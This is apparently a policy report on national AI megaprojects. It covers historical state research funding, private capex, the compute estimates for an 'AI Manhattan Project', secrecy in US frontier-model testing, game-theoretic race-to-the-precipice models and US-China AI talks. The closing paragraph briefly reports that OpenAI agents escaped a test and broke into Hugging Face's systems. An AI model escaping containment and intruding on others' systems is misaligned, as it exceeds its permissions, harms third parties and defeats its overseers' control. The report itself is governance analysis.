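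The outcome can differ when one state is ahead. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning and *C* is 2, it pauses whatever the weaker state does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state races, because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it counts against the idea that a large American lead would allow more time for safety.

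Anyone who thinks human extinction would be more than nine times as bad as beating China would be good should find these thresholds low. But they depend heavily on the 15 percent risk, which the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. If racing gave the same speed advantage with a risk of only 1 percent, the thresholds in the first row would rise to about 38 and 171. The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute between people who think superintelligence is manageable and people who don't.

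Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium looks limited now but is growing as people take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence is mixed, since the Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and polls of voters don't measure what leaders will do. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The researchers expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder.

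### What Washington did instead

By December 2026 Congress had not created the commission's project. President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis mainly gives scientists access to companies' models. In autumn 2026 he took three further steps that leave general AI in private hands.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not give the government ownership of the companies' models or authority to direct their research.

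The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order signed by President Trump, mainly changes vocabulary, despite its title. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), agencies must, as far as the law allows, replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and policy documents, though laws keep the old term. An American official who promises leadership in "Super Intelligence" may therefore be referring only to AI such as better chatbots.

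On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

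The Force has modest powers. It will review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend better responses, including ones that use the agencies' existing powers. Trump's announcement mentioned no budget, multiyear contracts or DX rating. Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies and includes IARPA, but leading the Force doesn't let him spend their money on a new project.

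Clayton talks about AI as if it were a race. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He also argued that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers. His view is close to the belief behind the first table above, in which the winner can probably keep control. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should have. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counted from the announcement.

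## Does state money speed progress toward general AI?

The case for a national AI project depends on public money buying progress that companies wouldn't make anyway. Most government programmes so far have been too small to show what very large sums would do.

| Programme and sponsor | Years | Money and its kind | Average per year | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan's trade ministry | 1982–92 | Over 50 billion yen spent | 5 billion yen | Computers that reason | Working machines that makers didn't adopt |
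| Strategic Computing, DARPA | 1983–93 | $1 billion spent | $100 million | Machines that see, speak and reason | Parallel computers and trained people |
| SyNAPSE, DARPA | 2008–14 | About $100 million (estimated total) | $17 million | Brain-like chips | TrueNorth, with few buyers |
| Human Brain Project, EU and partners | 2013–23 | €607 million received | €61 million | Simulated brain, research tools | Brain atlas and data platform |
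| MICrONS, IARPA | 2016–21 | $100 million announced | $20 million | Better learning algorithms | Map of mouse cortex |
| China Brain Project, Chinese government | From 2021 | 5 billion yuan, reported budget | Unclear | Brain science, brain-inspired computing | Under way |
| Genesis Mission, US agencies | From 2025 | Over $5 billion committed | Unclear | Doubled research productivity | 297 projects by October 2026 |
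| Agreements with four AI companies, Pentagon | From 2025 | $800 million, combined ceilings | At most $400 million over two years | Use of commercial models | Models in use, Anthropic excluded |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, Pentagon | Fiscal 2027 | $46.0 billion requested | $46.0 billion | Government-owned AI computing | No money by late November 2026 |

None of the finished programmes came near the cost of the Large Hadron Collider, whose construction averaged about $475 million a year, according to Levin and Maas.

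Private spending is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, 2026). At that rate, about $2 billion a day, they would spend the cost of Strategic Computing in half a day, or about a day and a half after adjusting for inflation. They would spend the equivalent of the Pentagon's $46 billion request in a little over three weeks. Fitzgerald calculated from the companies' quarterly results in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that by the end of October they had spent more than $515 billion of a planned $720–740 billion.

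The comparison is partly unfair to the state because capital spending buys buildings and equipment, some of it unrelated to AI, while a research programme mostly pays people. A small sum that reaches the right people early may matter more than a large data centre later. The history of neural networks is a good place to look for an example.

### Who paid for neural networks

In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, began work on the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research supported him. Much like a neuron in TrueNorth, a perceptron adds up weighted inputs. It answers 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. After a wrong answer it changes each weight:

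new *w*ᵢ = old *w*ᵢ + *η*(*t* − *y*)*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the input, *t* is the correct answer, *y* is the perceptron's answer and *η* is a small step. If the perceptron answers 0 when the correct answer is 1, the weights of all the active inputs go up a little, making a 1 more likely next time. Training a language model follows the same principle, but across many layers.

In 1958 the Navy showed reporters the perceptron, which could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Navy spoke of future machines that would walk, talk and be conscious. But Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in a 1969 book that a perceptron with a single layer of weights can't learn some very simple patterns, and American agencies put most of their AI money into programs that manipulated symbols by rules.

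Rosenblatt was probably not essential, since Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had built a similar learning machine at Stanford by 1960. But the military funded their work too. Without military money, neural networks might have remained theoretical for longer, because few companies in the 1950s would have paid for a machine with no foreseeable commercial use.

Canada's support came when neural networks were out of fashion. Geoffrey Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because the military paid for so much American AI research and he didn't want its money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that gets much of its funding from Canadian governments, helped bring him there. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, where he met regularly with Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and others who still believed in the approach. Two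 years later Hinton and his colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. The method revived interest in the field, though researchers soon no longer needed it. In 2012 Hinton's students trained the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom.

Somebody would probably have made the breakthrough in neural networks without CIFAR. By 2011 a Swiss laboratory was already winning image-recognition contests with neural networks trained on graphics processors, and both the chips and large sets of labelled pictures were becoming easier to get. CIFAR plausibly saved the field a few years by keeping a small group of researchers in touch, which is still a remarkable return on spending that went mostly to salaries and meetings.

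DARPA resumed funding neural network research in about 2009 with a small programme called Deep Learning, which supported LeCun's group in New York, Andrew Ng's at Stanford and Bengio's in Montreal, among others. It paid for useful work on images and language. But Hinton's students were already working with Microsoft on speech recognition, so companies were close to investing on their own, and the boom probably wouldn't have started much later without DARPA's programme. At the same time, DARPA was running SyNAPSE, a larger programme to develop brain-like chips, which did much less for AI.

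### Does public research draw in private research?

Economists have tried to measure how companies respond to public research money in general. This is difficult because governments don't hand it out at random. If they favour industries with good prospects, private research will rise in those industries even if the public money does nothing.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, got around this by using defence budgets, with data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms. Wars and foreign threats change a country's defence research budget for reasons that have little to do with any one industry's prospects. If, for example, aerospace usually gets 40 percent of that budget and chemicals 2 percent, the predicted gain from a $1 billion increase is $400 million for aerospace and $20 million for chemicals. The economists used such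 predictions to isolate the effect of public money on the research that companies later paid for themselves.

Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led, on average, to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm, and that the extra private research raised productivity. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries. A government that pays for AI research may therefore speed up its rivals' companies as well as its own.

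The percentages don't carry over directly to AI. In an industry where the state spends $1 billion on research and companies spend $5 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring $250–300 million of private money, which is plausible. US agencies obligated about $2.8 billion a year in the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues collected. If the agencies added 10 percent, or $280 million, and the four big technology companies responded by raising their capital spending by 5 to 6 percent, the companies would spend another $36–44 billion, which is implausible. Neither the contracts nor the capital spending is strictly research spending, but the mismatch is too large for that to matter. The finding comes from industries in which the state provided a much larger share of total spending.

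In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research, the economists say that crowding in may happen if public money covers large fixed costs or produces knowledge that other firms can use, or if firms have trouble borrowing. Crowding out may happen if something essential, such as specialised engineers, is scarce. The state and the companies then compete for the same people, and total research may not grow.

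Frontier AI has very large fixed costs, but companies have so far been able to pay them. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Engineers, chips and electricity are scarce. State funding therefore looks less likely to crowd in private investment than it did when Hinton needed a salary, though published research can still help everyone.

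This could change if investors lose patience. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. A year earlier the figure was plus $36.4 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*. For 2027, Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies will have capital spending of up to $1.16 trillion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. If lenders refused to cover a shortfall like that, public money could keep projects going that would otherwise stop.

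There is less research on how DARPA manages programmes. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) examines 25 young companies funded by ARPA-E, the Energy Department agency modelled on DARPA. These companies patented more than similar companies it did not fund, including applicants it had rejected. They had no clear advantage over other clean-technology companies in raising venture capital or surviving.

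*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compared winners and losers of US Air Force research contests for small businesses. Winning helped a firm attract venture capital and further military contracts if the contest let firms propose their own ideas, but had no measurable effect on either if the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. This supports Kahn in his argument with Cooper over Strategic Computing's demonstrations. But both studies measure how small companies fared, and a programme can help companies without advancing a whole field.

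### How large a training run could a state afford?

A national project might differ from all of these programmes simply by being enormous. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI what the United States could train by the end of 2027 if it spent as heavily as it had on its largest past projects. The calculation runs as follows:

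1. Income. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in 2025. During the Apollo programme NASA peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger figure.
2. Hardware. They assume that 80 percent of the money buys hardware, which is $195 billion a year.
3. Chips. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP a second per dollar with 16-bit numbers, and they expect this to improve by 30 percent a year. Three years of purchases would therefore provide 195 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP a second, as much as 17 million H100s.
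4. Use. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, but a training run reaches only about 40 percent of the chips' peak. Together these leave 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP a second.
5. Time. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the answer would be half as much.

Berg and Ho also made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers and assuming that one project took over most of the hardware, which would give it the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They calculated a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, but the assumptions in steps 4 and 5 give only about 1.8 × 10^29. The lower figure is still close to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29, which is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

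Much of this gain comes from pooling computing power. In 2025 Berg and Ho expected private buyers to spend about as much on chips as their hypothetical project would. They estimate that merely putting existing computing power under one organisation would give it four to five times as much as the largest developer has, and bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

Planned private spending has since exceeded the project's Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion. The four companies' guidance for 2026 is about three times that amount and, as a share of GDP, about six times the Manhattan Project. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

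The same calculation for the four companies' $730 billion, at the chip prices Berg and Ho expected for 2026, gives 0.8 × 730 billion × 2.86 × 10^10 × 0.8 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. One year of private spending would therefore buy as large a training run as three years of the national project. This estimate is too high, because the companies' budgets also pay for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its budget to the rising price of memory chips. If half of the money buys AI hardware and the four companies share it equally, each could manage about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP from a year's purchases. That is still more than 800 times the compute used to train GPT-4, although no company would withhold all its new chips from customers for a hundred days.

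In 2020 Levin and Maas imagined a crash programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. Ten times SpaceX's planned spending for 2027 would be nearly $2.8 trillion, or about 9 percent of US GDP. A government could reach that level only by spending on the scale of a major war.

### Chips, power and people

Some of what a project needs takes time to produce, whatever the budget. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, Fitzgerald reports. If chipmakers are already selling everything they can produce, a large government order will raise prices or take chips from other buyers. The DX rating proposed for a national project would legally put its orders ahead of other buyers'. Supply grows only when manufacturers add capacity. Long-term public orders might encourage them to do so,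 but private customers already want more than they can make.

Electricity is the limit Berg and Ho examine most closely. They calculate that a centralised run would need 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City uses on average and about eight times the capacity of Colossus 2. Power stations of more than three gigawatts have taken around five years to build. They are still optimistic, because American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

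The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts with cooling. Newer, more efficient chips would need much less, but Berg and Ho also seem to multiply by the 40 percent utilisation from step 4. A chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed usually draws much more than 40 percent of its peak power. Without that adjustment, the project would need up to 18.5 gigawatts. Spreading the run over several sites would make the power easier to find. In an earlier report, Epoch AI estimated that single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing for 2030, could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

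Researchers can't start with a run of this size either. They first train smaller models to learn which designs still work at larger scales, and some of these experiments have to wait for the results of others. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer, and more human effort, than expected. Few people have done this work, and the leading companies already employ many of them. A state project would have to hire them away or take over their employers.

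All of this assumes that more compute leads to general AI. Levin and Maas also describe a future in which only one idea is missing, and it costs almost nothing to apply. A national project would then have no particular advantage over a university department.

### How a state could slow the work down

If pooling computing power gains about a year, a government has to arrange it in much less than a year to come out ahead. The Pentagon's unfunded $46 billion request suggests that the US government might not move that quickly. A takeover of private computing would also bring lawsuits, and engineers would have to combine software that rival companies had built for different chips.

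Secrecy rules would add to the delay, judging by Anthropic's 18 months of vetting. Many researchers at the leading laboratories are foreign citizens, who would struggle to get security clearances. Others would refuse to work for the military, as Hinton did in the 1980s.

The companies also expect to pay for their next chips by selling access to their current ones. If a project took those chips for a long training run, the companies would lose that income, and the state would have to replace it or accept slower growth afterwards.

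A single project might also choose the wrong method. Japan chose logic programming and DARPA chose hand-written rules, while neural networks survived partly because a Canadian institute supported them. Separate companies duplicate a lot of work, and a merged project could save time by sharing what each has learned. But it would be safest to merge them only after researchers agreed on what remained to be done, and by then the companies might be close to finishing on their own.

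## Secrecy and rivalry across the cases

Security clearances and classified work could slow a national AI project, but most of the research in these cases was open. Secrecy usually began when a government used a finished product for sensitive work.

### What outsiders could see

| Case | What outsiders can learn | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's research programmes | Goals, targets and many results | How well some military systems perform |
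| MICrONS | The brain map and recordings | Whether spy agencies use the algorithms |
| Human Brain Project | Results, atlas and software | Very little |
| China's newest supercomputers | Papers by scientists who used them | Official speeds and full designs |
| Genesis Mission | University projects and awards | How much computing goes to weapons |
| Commercial models on classified networks | Suppliers, contract ceilings, some disputed terms | Prompts, answers and most uses |

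A sponsor that wants outside scientists to work on a hard problem has to describe it to them, and IARPA gave away no secrets by releasing data on a mouse's brain. An analyst's questions to a language model are much more sensitive, because they can reveal whom an agency is watching. China's newest supercomputers are an exception to this openness about research, because their owners kept the machines themselves secret.

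Commercial secrecy now adds to government secrecy. Universities did much of the research for Strategic Computing and published it, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. Chinese officials trying to judge American progress face trade secrets as well as classification. American officials have a slightly easier job because BAAI and other Chinese laboratories release many of their models.

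### The Super Intelligence Office

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, in line with President Trump's order on vocabulary. The office supplies AI tools to the whole department. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its existing programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption.

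Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that since the change, the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions listed other officials. The Pentagon would not tell her who was running the Maven Smart System, the command software that Palantir built and the armed forces increasingly depend on. An anonymous source said that its director, an army colonel, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

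Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now heads an AI start-up, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." He has a point, because China would learn little from a list of managers about what the software can do, while members of Congress and suppliers need to know who is responsible for it. Trump's order required new wording, which the office could have adopted without removing names. The office has been changing its website in stages, so some of the information may return.

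### Unpublished tests for frontier models

The White House was also secretive about its plan for testing frontier models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that let developers volunteer a model for government review up to 30 days before release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), classified tests of hacking ability determine which models qualify, and the order creates no licensing requirement.

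On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it would not reveal the contents or who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that officials met those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day. Officials told the companies they would not publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

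The headline of Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) refers to "secret safety measures", but the reports from that week describe consultation and briefings, not a signed agreement.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the government's exact thresholds could train a model to score just below them. But Axios notes that the June order classified only the tests and thresholds, not the whole framework. The framework should also contain rules on confidentiality, insider risk and which "trusted partners" get early access to a model. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) says the White House also did not explain how it would report results.

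The secrecy could also weaken the scheme, because companies that officials haven't briefed may decide not to volunteer. In a letter quoted in ARY News' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026), five Democratic senators warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" could make Chinese models seem cheaper and more predictable.

A Semafor columnist criticised the plan, noting that safety tests for cars and medicines are public, but he suspected that the government had little to hide yet. If he is right, secrecy may be hiding how immature the tests are, and foreign governments could easily overestimate them.

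Outsiders who can't read the rules have to rely on the testers' independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. The companies' September accord with Trump is more open, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out the accord's four layers of checks.

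### Secret patents in the Second World War

Secrecy can slow a country's own inventors as well as its rivals. Good evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines what happened to those inventions and the firms behind them.

Congress authorised patent secrecy orders in July 1940. Examiners sent reviewers from four agencies any application that seemed relevant to defence, and one recommendation was enough for an order. Applicants could not appeal, and those who disclosed an invention without permission risked two years in prison. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled most of the orders still in force on 30 November 1945.

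Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would mislead. Gross instead used the common date on which secrecy ended. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared each group with other patents of the same type and year, counting the later patents that cited them as closely related. He had records of 8,475 secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979.

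Longer secrecy reduced later invention, at least for firms outside the government's wartime research programme. Relative to comparable patents, these firms' secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years without ending whole lines of research.

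Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks they probably did less research in the field, because large firms, which would find it easier to rely on trade secrets, changed their patenting less.

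Patents from the government's research contractors showed no measurable loss of citations, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions. A national AI project might likewise protect its own staff from most of the harm from secrecy, while universities and other companies lost access to the results.

The orders also seem to have kept inventions out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 new technical words from the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. But other wartime restrictions ended at about the same time, and word use in publications can't show whether spies obtained the inventions. Soviet agents stole atomic bomb secrets, but Gross left the bomb's patents out of his analysis.

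### A model of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines one way openness could be dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

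A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader wants the highest safety level *s* that gives its closest rival no reason to overtake. To overtake, the rival must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, so its expected payoff is almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if *d*/*e* is higher than 1.

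With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 0.6. The table shows what would happen at other levels.

| Leader's safety | Rival's payoff if it overtakes | Rival's payoff if it doesn't | Best choice for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Overtake |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No reason to overtake |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Let the leader win |

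At 0.6 the leader would lose the race, and at 0.3 it would be taking more risk than it needed to.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, or not even that. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

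| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety. Cutting safety a little would raise a team's chance of winning only slightly, and the team would face extra risk whenever it won. Once capabilities are public, closely matched teams know how close they are, and the leader must give up most of its safety to stay ahead. A team with a large lead can still choose complete safety, as it would have done without that information.

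The second row shows an exception. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, making capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own, though it is still safest if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own.

When capabilities are public, having more competitors raises the chance of disaster. In the first row, it rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

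In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Public tests have since made companies easier to rank, but nobody knows how much work still remains before general AI.

The model leaves out verification, and including it could reverse the conclusion about secrecy. Teams in the model may learn how capable a rival is, but they can't inspect the rival's precautions or make a binding agreement. In a trust dilemma, each side will hold back if it has good enough evidence that the other is doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder, but they don't include this effect in their calculations.

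They also assume that a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. Even a shared danger may not restrain anyone. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players can race however large the catastrophe would be if each expects its rival to cause it anyway, since waiting then brings no protection. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can reduce the danger by pausing, so a large enough catastrophe deters it.

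### The German bomb and the missile gap

In the race model, public information is always correct, but governments often misjudge their rivals. Suppose the leader in the earlier example is ahead by 0.5, enough for complete safety, but thinks its lead is only 0.2. It will choose a safety level of 0.4 and accept an unnecessary 60 percent chance of disaster.

The opposite mistake is less dangerous in this example. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 but thinks its lead is 0.5, it will choose complete safety. A rival that knows the truth can then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, which leaves about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Everyone is still safer than if the leader had known its true position.

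Fear of a German atomic bomb is the best-known case of overestimating a rival. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and this fear drove the early American work. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, but American investigators found convincing evidence of this only in November 1944, in papers at Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project continued anyway and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

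The Americans reasonably worried about a German atomic bomb, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and being second to build one could have been catastrophic. But better intelligence about the German program in 1942 might have removed their main reason for hurrying.

Secrecy on both sides prolonged the mistaken American belief in a "missile gap" in the late 1950s. In 1958 American analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. President Eisenhower had reasons to doubt that the United States was falling behind, including photographs from secret spy flights, but he didn't want to reveal his sources. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped lower the official estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000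 Minuteman missiles, although the supposed gap was not the only reason.

Satellite images could settle that argument because analysts could count the launchers in them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they were ahead. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not which model is training inside it. Hastings-Woodhouse's ideas for verification include controls built into AI chips.

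### Real reactions and budget arguments

In some cases a rival clearly caused new spending. The United States created DARPA because of Sputnik and began the Manhattan Project largely because of Germany. Among the AI programmes, the best example is the privately funded MCC consortium, which American companies founded partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation plan. Britain's Alvey programme was also a reaction to Japan.

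In other cases officials mainly used the rival to argue for money. Kahn wanted a large computing programme before he cited Japan, and DARPA's director later admitted to exaggerating the threat. Gil has similarly used China to defend the Genesis Mission, with less success so far. Legislators may take China very seriously and still dislike how an agency wants to spend money.

SyNAPSE and MICrONS show no clear sign of foreign rivalry, and American scientists were preparing the BRAIN Initiative before Europe chose the Human Brain Project.

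China has reacted more clearly to American restrictions than to any American research programme. Export controls gave it a strong reason to support its own chipmakers. But China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, years before the broadest American controls, so it would probably have spent heavily on chips even without the controls.

A budget argument can provoke a race even if the official making it exaggerates. Cooper privately thought Japan was far behind, but foreign governments could hear only what DARPA said in public. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. None of the eight cases proves this for general AI, because no published record shows a government changing its plans in response to a rival's general AI project. Rendall and colleagues think there is still time to avoid provoking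 China into such a race.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called this the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name reflects Washington's new vocabulary, so it doesn't mean the two sides are negotiating limits on superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November.

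The incident channel could soon be useful. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The officials would have to take that explanation largely on trust, because the two countries have no agreed way to inspect each other's AI laboratories.
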